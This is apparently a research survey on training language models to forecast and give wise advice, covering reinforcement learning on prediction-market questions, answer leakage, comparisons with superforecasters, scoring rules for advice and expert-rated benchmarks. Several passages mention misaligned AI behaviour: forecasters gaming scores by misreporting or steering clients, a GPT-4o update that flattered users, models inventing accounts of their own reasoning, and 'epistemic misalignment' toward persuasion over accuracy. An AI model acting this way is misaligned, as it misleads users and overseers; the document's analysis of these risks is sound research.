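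Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the Brier score with the sign reversed. The Brier score is enough on its own here because the model gives only a probability, with no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose. They later added 100,000 machine-written questions.

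| Forecaster, on 1,265 later questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading commercial model of the time that was probably ten to a hundred times larger. The market easily beat both. Still, in a simulation that bet one share on every question, the trained model made $52, against $39 for o1, so it was sometimes right when it disagreed with the market. The simulation allowed one cent per trade for costs, which may be generous.

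### Drift towards 0% and 100%

A model trained on a proper score can still make poorly calibrated forecasts if the learning algorithm distorts the score. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely but gave it a probability of 0.000.

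The problem comes from dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half of the model's forecasts say 75% while the other half say 85%. If the event happens, the higher forecasts have the better Brier score by 0.04. If it doesn't, they have the worse one by 0.16. Since 0.8 × 0.04 equals 0.2 × 0.16, the two effects cancel and the forecasts stay centred on 80%. Dividing by σ makes both gaps the same size, so the better half always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse half −1. The 85% forecasts score better 80% of the time, so their average advantage is +0.6 and training pushes the forecasts up.

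*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier work on yes-or-no questions to show how dividing by the standard deviation of the scores distorts forecasts. In large groups, training pushes the forecasts towards each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to one. In the example, the true probabilities are 80% and 20% and the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.08, so the target for the likelier outcome is 40/(40 + 2.5), or 94%. The target moves as the forecasts approach it, and here it stops only at 100%. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecasts, though in the paper's experiments it made them too extreme. Removing the division improved both the Brier and the log scores and left accuracy about the same.

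Turtel and colleagues also dropped the division, and the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Some outputs then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so they had to add penalties for both. With those penalties and the larger question set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

### Writing questions from the news

Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions. Most are yes-or-no, so a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of being rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from about 248,000 news articles instead. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, each with background, resolution criteria and a short answer. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A second model removed questions that the article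 didn't settle and kept the best of the rest. This reduced about 745,000 questions to 52,183, which form the OpenForesight dataset. Generating the training set cost about $2,200, so the number of questions is no longer much of a constraint for events that newspapers cover.

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone produced badly calibrated forecasts. The second reward, which they call the Brier score alone, is the same as the full RLCR reward, because their version of the score for free-form answers already includes correctness. It gave good calibration, but about 40% of the model's answers were "Unknown" with a confidence near 0. The third reward added another point for a correct answer, which reduced this share to about 4% and raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

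An honest guess still earned slightly more on average than "Unknown", so the "Unknown" answers weren't reward hacking in Tan and colleagues' sense. Under RLCR, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, and most questions about the future are hard enough for that small margin to matter. Adding the accuracy point has the same effect as halving the weight on the Brier score. The same guess then earns 0.055, as the second row of the table of average rewards shows, which is a stronger incentive relative to the rest of the reward. RLCR's theorem identifies the best policy, but training can still settle well short of it if the reward is nearly flat.

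The final system, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from May to August 2025, though several larger models gave more correct answers. Training on yes-or-no questions alone barely helped with open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The researchers therefore used both types.

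### Leaked answers

Training and testing on resolved questions both depend on the model not already knowing the outcomes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish "feature leakage", where the evidence supplied with a question includes information from after the forecast date, from "parametric leakage", where the outcome was in the model's pretraining data. Either kind inflates test scores and, in training, rewards the model for finding or recalling the answer instead of forecasting it.

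In OpenForesight, the question-writing model was instructed not to reveal the answer, yet more than 40% of the selected questions contained it word for word. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on the unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. They had a model rewrite the passages that revealed answers, then deleted any question that still contained its answer. They also retrieved articles from fixed monthly archives instead of search engines, because publishers update old pages and later events affect search rankings. They used only articles published at least a month before the question resolved.

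Some leaks come from the choice of questions. A question such as "Will the minister resign before December?" can resolve in July only if the answer is yes, so a set of resolved questions collected in July will include the resignations but miss the ministers who stayed. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also showed the model each training question just once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it would already have been trained on the outcomes of later questions.

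Even careful backtests leave room for doubt. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median of a group of elite human forecasters. The system's developers acknowledged leakage in 1.65% of its search results. That rate is low, but the system led by only 0.003, so leakage could account for the lead.

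### Learning from tomorrow's events

The surest protection is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this daily. The system gathers about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will be 84–85°F. At 20:00 a model searches the web and assigns probabilities. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Over eight days, three small open models improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

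About 36% of the questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Discarding them is harmless only if late results resemble those that arrive on time. If postponed votes are mostly ones that the government expected to lose, a model trained on the rest will learn to overestimate the chance that bills pass. The models could also look up prediction-market prices while searching, so some of the improvement may come from learning to copy those prices. A one-day wait suits questions about temperatures and prices much better than questions about the effects of a policy, let alone outcomes decades away.

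AlphaBet, a system from Ye and colleagues, creates several training tasks from each event by having the model forecast it on different dates before the outcome. On each date, the model searches an archive restricted to articles available by then, reads what it finds and gives probabilities for all the possible outcomes. Each forecast is scored when the event resolves. This produced 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events.

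Training lowered the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from March to May 2026, and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. These Brier scores add up the squared errors over all outcomes, so they run higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Training on just one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, lowering the score by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the market closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

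Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence between the original and trained models to test whether training had improved the model's search or its judgment of the evidence. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. When the same model read each set of articles, it scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the set the trained model had found. Most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and some of it remained when neither model had any articles.

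A model that gets better at reporting forecasts doesn't necessarily get better at searching, though. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model with the OpenForesight method, which supplies the articles in advance, it searched and read less than before training, and its Brier score got slightly worse. AlphaBet's forecasts still scored much worse than the crowd's on the log score.

### How AI forecasters compare with experts

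The strongest AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best human ones. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081, and the institute projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

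Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. The institute lists this among its caveats and planned a new round for the autumn. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected that AI systems did best on questions drawn from data series, while in April superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. By July, Cassi's system had overtaken superforecasters on the market questions too.

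Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

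In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now considers them close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Cup's standings that August support his view, since bots held five of the top ten places. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks specialised systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and general-purpose models are about six months behind.

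It is hard to tell how much of this is due to training on outcomes. Cassi's system also breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, any of which could help without outcome training. Controlled comparisons like Ye and colleagues' are better evidence of the training's effect, and they show solid gains from a weaker starting point.

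The leaderboards also cover only questions that resolve. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score that forecast against what happened. The client deciding whether to risk the company needs two such forecasts, one for each choice.

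## Why wise advice has no resolved outcome to score

If the client stakes the company, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened had they played safe. If they play safe, nobody can score the forecast for staking it. This is one premise in a broader argument against scoring wise advice by its outcomes:

1. The client sees only the result of the option they chose.
2. That result reflects luck as well as judgement.
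3. It often arrives too late to train on.
4. People disagree about whether it was a good result.
5. Therefore, no score based on outcomes makes wise advice the best policy.

Each premise holds for some decisions and fails for others, and the conclusion is too strong as worded.

### Hard to solve and hard to score

Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems, and they list seven things that can make a problem intractable. Some of these make an outcome score useless, but others barely affect it.

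| What makes the problem intractable | Effect on an outcome score |
|---|---|
| Values that share no common scale | Nobody can add the gains and losses into one result |
| An outcome that changes the client's preferences | The mark depends on whether the old or the new preferences decide it |
| Outcomes that nobody can list in advance | A forecaster can't give them probabilities, though people can still judge the result afterwards |
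| Strong dependence on starting conditions (chaos) | Luck dominates any single result |
| An underlying process that changes over time | Old results describe a situation that no longer exists |
| A situation far beyond past experience | There are few comparable cases to average |
| A best answer that would take infeasible computation to find | Almost none |

Go belongs in the last row. Nobody can calculate the best move, but every game has a winner, and programs have become superhuman by learning from who won. The weather is chaotic, yet meteorologists score their forecasts every day. Conflicts of value are a bigger obstacle to scoring, because they leave the scorer unsure what to measure. The list omits the problem of seeing only one option's result, since that affects ordinary decisions too.

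### Only one option gets a result

A client can sometimes work out what the other option would have brought. A town that decides against a flood barrier can still measure how high the river rose and estimate what a barrier would have saved. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a score that gives a recommendation the value it would have had in the circumstances that actually arose, whether or not the client followed it. The score requires that the advice not change those circumstances. This is true of the river but not of a company, whose fortunes depend on what its owner decides to do with it.

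For decisions like the company's, the client could ask for a forecast for each option, score the forecast for the option it chooses and cancel the other. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward lying. A firm is choosing between solar and wind energy. Current estimates put the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The firm will invest in whichever looks better after the expert reports, and will pay the expert for any improvement in accuracy, measured by a rescaled Brier score.

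If the expert is honest, the firm picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind estimate. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the firm picks solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar estimate. The firm then makes the worse investment, and because it never tries wind, it never finds out that the wind forecast was false.

A forecaster may also prefer the option that is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the client takes the first action, and the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.69 under the logarithmic score. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action, the client takes the second, more predictable one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56. The example comes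 from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that when a single forecaster advises a client who always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

One remedy is for the client to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues prove that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if each one has some chance of being picked. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses a scoring rule that divides the score by the probability of the client picking the chosen option. If the firm has a 5% chance of picking wind and does pick it, the score for the wind forecast is multiplied by 20. On average, this cancels the effect that influencing the choice would have on the forecaster's score. But the client must sometimes take an option that looks worse, and Hudson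 points out that people often can't commit to that. A developer can't solve this by making the worse option ever rarer, because the amount of training data needed would grow without limit.

Hudson's remedy is to have two or more forecasters compete, with each receiving its accuracy score minus the average of its rivals' scores. A forecaster who steers the client towards a predictable option gains nothing, because the rivals' scores rise as well. The client can then always take the option they prefer. The central proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment, so the method isn't ready to use for a company yet. Still, it shows that the unseen option is less of an obstacle than it first appears.

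Advice is also harder to train on than forecasts, because GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group. The result of the June vote is enough to score every forecast in the group, but the company's fate shows only how the advice the client followed turned out.

### Luck and the flood barrier

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a £10 million flood barrier. During the barrier's working life, there is a 5% chance of a flood that would do £400 million of damage without it. On average the barrier would prevent £20 million of damage, twice its cost, so the town should build it. But there is a 95% chance that no such flood comes, and then the adviser who recommended the barrier will appear to have wasted the money, while one who dismissed the risk will appear shrewd.

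People do judge decisions this way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the standard experiment on "outcome bias", a term it traces to Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's work in 1988. Participants rate a decision, learn how it turned out and rate it again. Those who show outcome bias lower their rating when the decision happens to turn out badly. They may also show hindsight bias, remembering the outcome as more likely than they had thought it was. For example, after thirty years without a flood, a resident may sincerely recall that the risk was negligible.

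If residents only mark the advice as right or wrong, collecting more marks makes the model's advice worse. Over thousands of towns, residents would mark the advice to build a barrier as wrong about 95% of the time, and a model trained on those marks would learn to advise against building. The marks have to include the size of the gain or loss.

Scored in money, a barrier gains £390 million if a flood comes and loses £10 million if none does. The average gain is £10 million, but the standard deviation is about £87 million. The table shows how slowly luck averages out, assuming the towns can measure the damage they avoided.

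| Number of independent barriers | Standard error of the average gain | Chance that the barriers have paid for themselves overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £87 million | 5% |
| 10 | £28 million | 40% |
| 100 | £8.7 million | 88% |
| 300 | £5 million | 98% |

It takes about 300 independent barriers for the average gain of £10 million to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. But towns on one coast face the same storms, and a correlation of 0.05 between their results would make 300 barriers as informative as about 19 independent ones.

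Luck adds the same noise to scores for forecasts of rare events, so it is not a problem only for advice. If the true chance of a flood is 5%, the Brier score needs about 475 cases to separate a forecaster who says 5% from one who says 1%, by the same threshold. Training can also cope with noisy scores if they are right on average and there are enough of them. Old newspapers supply tens of thousands of forecasting questions, but nobody has a comparable archive of flood barriers, let alone of decisions about staking a company.

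### Results that arrive too late

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, published *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* in 2024. The article argues that how far developers can train a model on outcomes depends on how far ahead it forecasts. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can write, answer and resolve enough questions for a model to pick up rules of thumb that nobody could put into words. For events one to twelve months away, there is less data, but developers can still learn which kinds of reasoning tend to work. Beyond a year, the article predicts that there will be no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, informed by what worked over shorter periods.

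Forethought suggests shortening the wait with a model that has seen no data from the last thirty years, because developers could test its long-range forecasts on events that have already happened. Such a model would be hard to build, and it would help less with advice. The historical record shows what followed from the decisions people made, but little about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A record that took thirty years to collect may also be out of date if the climate or the market has changed. Developers could score advice by early signs of its eventual result, but they would need evidence that those signs predict it.

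The outcome of wise advice isn't always delayed, though. One of Johnson and colleagues' examples is Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. She advises them to compromise for now and put their relationship first. She may know within weeks whether they are speaking again.

### Disagreement about what counts as good

Suppose the flood barrier would destroy a salt marsh. A resident who values the marsh at £5 million thinks the barrier gains £5 million on average, while a neighbour who values it at £15 million thinks it loses £5 million. They may agree about the chance of a flood and the cost of the damage, and results from 300 more barriers wouldn't settle their disagreement. Another resident may refuse to put a price on the marsh, which leaves no total to compare. A developer can choose a price and train on it, but the score will then reward agreement with the developer's price.

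A client's preferences may also change. Someone who loses the company may come to enjoy a quieter life and be glad they took the risk, even though the loss was a disaster by the preferences they had when they asked for advice.

The adviser can influence the verdict too, for instance by telling the client in advance what success will look like. Della Penna's rule is that a report may inform the decision but "must not write its own answer key". The paper also calculates the effect of breaking this rule. If the evaluator's verdict can differ by up to ε in probability from an uninfluenced evaluator's, and payments to the adviser vary over a range L, the advantage of honest advice over dishonest advice shrinks by as much as 2Lε. With payments from £0 to £100 and an ε of 0.05, the advantage shrinks by up to £10. Larger payments don't help, because they increase the possible gain from influencing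 the verdict in the same proportion.

### When an outcome score can work

The argument's conclusion is false if the client can measure the value of the result as a number. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the client can then give the adviser a share of that value. An adviser who receives 1% of the town's net gain can expect £100,000 from recommending the barrier and nothing from recommending against it. The adviser therefore does best by giving the best advice, even though the town sees the result of only one option.

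The town then can't also use the payment to get a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment never rewards bad recommendations, the only part of the forecast it can strictly reward the adviser for reporting honestly is the average value the client can expect. Suppose instead that the payment is a version of the Brier score in which a perfect forecast earns 1. If the best option could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes and a bad option leads to one known outcome, an adviser who forecasts honestly expects to earn 0.25 for recommending the best option and 1 for the bad one, and so recommends the bad one. A client who pays in shares can find out how much the adviser thinks the venture is worth, but the shares give the adviser no strict incentive to estimate the chance of bankruptcy honestly.

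Chen and colleagues find that, roughly speaking, a client can use payment to get an expert to reveal the option the client would prefer if and only if a suitably well-behaved numerical scale can represent the client's preferences. The resident who won't price the marsh has no such scale. Hudson adds that people find it hard to specify their values even when they have a scale in principle, and that an outcome may change a client's values or ability to report them honestly.

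A more defensible conclusion is that an outcome score can reward wise advice if the client can measure how good the results are, soon enough and in enough comparable cases. Many business decisions meet these conditions reasonably well, but the decisions for which people most want wisdom usually fail at least one.

### Breaking advice into forecasts

An adviser's judgement may consist mostly of forecasts, and developers could train AI on those. For example, whether to build a flood barrier depends on the chance of a flood, the damage it would do and the cost of construction. An adviser who gets these right will rarely give terrible advice. Much foolish advice rests on bad predictions, so training on forecasts should help.

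Some forecasting questions come close to asking for judgement directly. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask an AI system whether they would change their minds about a topic after researching it for a day. A user can then do the research and score the answer, which could reveal that the system had left out something important. But the score depends on the user's opinion, so the system could do well by correctly predicting that the user would still hold a mistaken view after the research.

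Someone also has to choose the forecasts and decide how much each one matters. An adviser could predict whether Willa's children would be on good terms in a year if they compromised, and how much money each would give up. The children couldn't learn from either prediction how much money their relationship is worth.

### Averaging over many clients

A large trial can deal with both luck and the unseen option. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 participants by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of these later said they had followed its advice. The discussions didn't improve their long-term well-being compared with casual conversation.

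Nobody can know how a particular participant would have fared without the advice, but the comparison group shows how similar people fared on average. The trial also shows that whether people follow advice can be a misleading training signal, since a developer who used it would have thought that GPT-4o was doing well.

The same design could compare two advisers, but it would take thousands of people to produce a single verdict on each, and even a small training run needs thousands of verdicts. Trials also suit common decisions better than rare ones, and Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom in terms of avoiding large-scale errors. A company can't risk its survival 300 times, and a government may face a particular kind of crisis once in a generation. Even for common decisions, researchers have to choose which outcome to measure. For example, someone who gives up a comfortable job on principle may report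 lower well-being for years without regretting the decision.

### A difference of degree

Truthfulness has no perfect answer key either. Evans and colleagues accept that nobody fully knows what is true and that any procedure for deciding it will make mistakes. Some factual questions, such as the effect of minimum wages, remain in dispute. Even settled answers may be wrong, so Evans and colleagues would let an AI system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. If truthfulness can still be a workable standard, why can't wisdom?

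This objection is largely right. We have more independent evidence to settle a question about a vote in parliament than one about the effect of a minimum wage, and less still to settle whether staking a company was the right decision. But the amount of evidence doesn't neatly separate truthfulness from wisdom, because the wage question is factual and still has no agreed answer.

A truthful system, however, can avoid most serious errors by hedging or declining to answer. Evans and colleagues suggest that on minimum wages it could report surveys of economists and summarise the arguments, like a knowledgeable journalist. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier can't hedge this way, because not building it is also a choice and the flood may come anyway. An adviser who only summarised the arguments would meet the standard for truthfulness but leave the town with the same decision to make.

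### Epistemic misalignment

A weak answer key could make AI advisers misleading, which is worse than slowing progress and leaving them mediocre. Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects that as AI systems do more of the work of building tools for finding out what is true, anyone with enough computing power will be able to make those tools very strong. It warns that if the training signal is slightly wrong, the tools could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. The article calls this "epistemic misalignment" and describes it as essentially Goodhart's law.

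In the article, forecasting is the least worrying case, because results expose bad tools, and conceptual research is the most worrying. A good clarification of a concept and a merely satisfying one can feel the same to the reader, so training on what readers find helpful could produce persuasive systems rather than accurate ones. Forethought gives the example of people following advice that seemed sound and handing over the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that are. Human judgement could provide a check, but it becomes relatively more expensive as machines do more of the other work. If AI judges are used instead, it is unclear whether their errors will shrink or compound as they train their successors.

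Forethought also asks what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated without clear ground truth. If an adviser is 80% confident that a company should put its workers' security ahead of growth, no later event will show whether the adviser was right. A developer could count how often careful reviewers later agree with such claims, but that would measure how well the adviser predicts reviewers' opinions. Forethought has no solution and calls for theoretical work and studies of how current tools fail. Thane Ruthenis, in the summary of a prize essay published by AI Impacts, similarly complains that philosophy and wisdom "currently lack a proper operationalization".

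This danger is still mostly hypothetical, and the article offers reasoning rather than measurements. The GPT-4o update that flattered users was a crude example, and OpenAI noticed the problem within days. A developer would find it much harder to detect an adviser that was subtly wrong about what matters in the long run.

### The case against aiming for wisdom

Oscar Delaney's prize essay, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, argues that developers shouldn't aim for wisdom yet. Delaney sees wisdom as intuition and compares it to one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players. That network proposes promising moves almost instantly, without giving reasons, and a slower search then examines how the game might continue. Delaney expects a wise AI adviser to be similarly unable to explain its advice, so people would have to take it on faith when they had little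 reason to trust the adviser.

Delaney prefers a "Peter Singer AI" to a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights may be excellent but are hard to verify. A Peter Singer AI would start from moral intuitions that people share and work out what follows in steps they can check. People would still make the overall moral judgements, though Delaney leaves open handing these over to wiser systems later, once people are very confident that they can trust them.

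The comparison with AlphaGo supports a stronger case than Delaney's essay makes. AlphaGo's developers didn't need the network to explain its moves, because they could see whether it won. If an AI advised on whether to stake the company, its developers would have neither an explanation to check nor a reliable result.

But whether wisdom is inscrutable depends on how it is defined. Johnson and colleagues' cardiologist can say why she consults her junior colleague, so her kind of wisdom needn't be. Careful reasoning may also be less transparent than Delaney hopes. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that language models make up accounts of their own thinking, so the steps a person checks may not be the ones that produced the advice. The person checking them also has to judge whether the argument started from the right considerations, which itself takes some wisdom.

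## Expert judgement as the label

When nobody can score the advice to stake the company by its result, a sensible client asks someone with good judgement whether the advice is sound. A developer can ask experts the same question about thousands of pieces of advice and train a model on their answers. Experts answer within minutes, and they can judge options that nobody took and decisions that come up only once. Expert judgement therefore avoids most of the obstacles to scoring advice by its outcome, provided that the experts' opinions reflect how wise the advice is and still do so when a model trains on them.

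### Ratings, comparisons and imitation

Experts can rate an answer (for instance, from 1 to 5), pick the better of two answers, or write an answer for the model to imitate.

Ratings are quick, but one expert's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons avoid that problem, although they produce a winner even when both answers are awful. Experts are also too slow to mark everything a model writes in training, so developers usually fit a second model, called a reward model, to a limited number of expert choices and let it do the marking. The standard formula gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that an expert prefers A to B at

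1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If experts prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is about 1. If they split evenly, the gap is 0. The formula gives the same result whether every expert finds the two answers equally good or half strongly prefer each one. If half the experts would build the flood barrier and half would save the salt marsh, the reward model learns to score the two options as equally good, even though there may be no expert who believes that.

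Training by imitation raises the probability of the expert's own words, so it needs no scores and doesn't reward the model for whatever impresses a rater. Its drawbacks are that experts have to write the answers and that the training signal doesn't identify which features of an answer made it wise.

### Leong's four approaches

Chris Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, a prize essay for the AI Impacts competition, compares four ways of using such material. Leong describes the assessments as "essentially hot-takes".

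| Approach | How it works | Leong's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train a separate model on the words of each person the developer considers wise | Good data may be scarce, and the wisest people may refuse to take part |
| Direct | Train a model with human demonstrations and ratings | Wisdom is very hard to evaluate, which makes Goodhart's law a bigger problem than usual |
| Principled | Work out what wisdom is and build a system that follows the principles | Fifty years might not be enough, and a partial theory would have large blind spots |
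| Scattergun | Show people sayings and anecdotes from a fixed stock, picked by a model trained on user ratings | The sayings are disconnected and come with little help in applying them |

The principled approach still needs ratings, because people would probably have to judge how well the system followed the principles. The scattergun approach also relies on ratings, but a model that can only select existing text has fewer ways to manipulate people.

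Leong also worries that the direct approach blends incompatible outlooks. Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a client who followed half of each man's advice might do badly at both. Separate copies would keep each outlook whole, and a client who saw them disagree would be less likely to trust any of them blindly.

Leong favours imitation, mainly because "X would say Y" is easier to check than "Y is wise". A developer can ask an investor whether she would advise against risking the company, but finding out whether her advice would be wise might take years of experience and some expensive mistakes. If X is dead, the developer can hold back some of X's writings and test the copy on those. Leong also thinks a copy that misleads its developer does less harm, because the developer ends up with a false belief about X's opinions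 instead of about what to do.

Imitation in effect turns a question about wisdom into a forecasting question. A model that imitates an investor can give a 70% probability that she would say no, and the developer can calculate the Brier score as soon as she replies. Her answer is ground truth in the sense used here, as long as she gives it before hearing the model's. But it establishes only what she would say, and inferring that her answer is wise depends on having chosen the right person.

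### Who picks the wise?

Leong replies that whoever hires the raters in the direct approach also makes this choice, and that naming the people imitated at least makes the choice visible. Different organisations can choose different people, and the first people chosen can point out who is missing. Many of the differences between the people chosen should have little effect, because wise people would often recommend similar things.

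The point about visibility is right. I don't need to know much about a model to object that its developer copied only investors, but few users could find out who rated an ordinary chatbot's answers.

The claim that differences even out is weaker. People tend to recommend others who think as they do, so a narrow first choice could become narrower. Developers would also be tempted to choose people by their track records, which brings back the problem of luck. Out of 1,000 advisers who guess at random on five yes-or-no decisions, about 31 will get all five right. The problem is worse for rare disasters, since 95% of the advisers who dismissed the flood risk will seem to have judged well.

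### Can a copy exceed its model?

A copy of an expert adviser can be better than the original at some things without being wiser. It can read more, answer at any hour and avoid bad days. If the adviser is right 70% of the time and errs at random, the majority verdict of nine independent answers from a faithful copy would be right 90% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't correct an error the adviser makes every time.

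To go further, Leong suggests giving copies information that the original lacked, having them debate one another and letting groups of them organise themselves. Leong also expects copies to inherit people's ability to invent new principles for new situations, which is the most doubtful step. A person who takes over a failing company learns for months and changes their mind, but the finished essays and conversations used to train a model record little of that process. Johnson and colleagues' worry about imitating a wise person's decisions without the metacognition behind them applies fully here. AlphaGo started by imitating strong players and went on to beat them, but this was possible because it could be trained on the result of each game.

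Scoring a model by how closely it matches experts can also discourage it from surpassing them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far short of matching their concrete approaches. This tests "X would say Y" with a whole field as X. A model that proposed something better than anything the field went on to do would score poorly for it.

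### TASTE: how far experts agree

All these uses assume that experts agree enough to provide a signal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this assumption on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns future systems, so nobody can yet check which projects were worth doing.

The study started with 93 proposals that human researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, an AI company. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, inferred the questions that might have prompted them. After some editing, there were 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged the 135 proposals.

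Four researchers judged each question's proposals, in three steps:

1. Each scored the proposals alone from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time researcher, and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.

Researchers had about six minutes per proposal to score alone and four for discussion. Baig and colleagues then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time. The other pair had taken no part in the researcher's discussion, so partners could not raise this rate merely by persuading each other.

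| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it seems to have helped them recognise which of their judgements deserved confidence. The 68% figure comes from only about 60 comparisons, however. Averaging scores didn't have the same benefit. When Baig and colleagues averaged researchers' confident solo scores with their partners' scores, agreement was 57%, slightly below the 59% for the confident scores alone.

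The final benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. 166 pairs met these criteria, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so each proposal was limited to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

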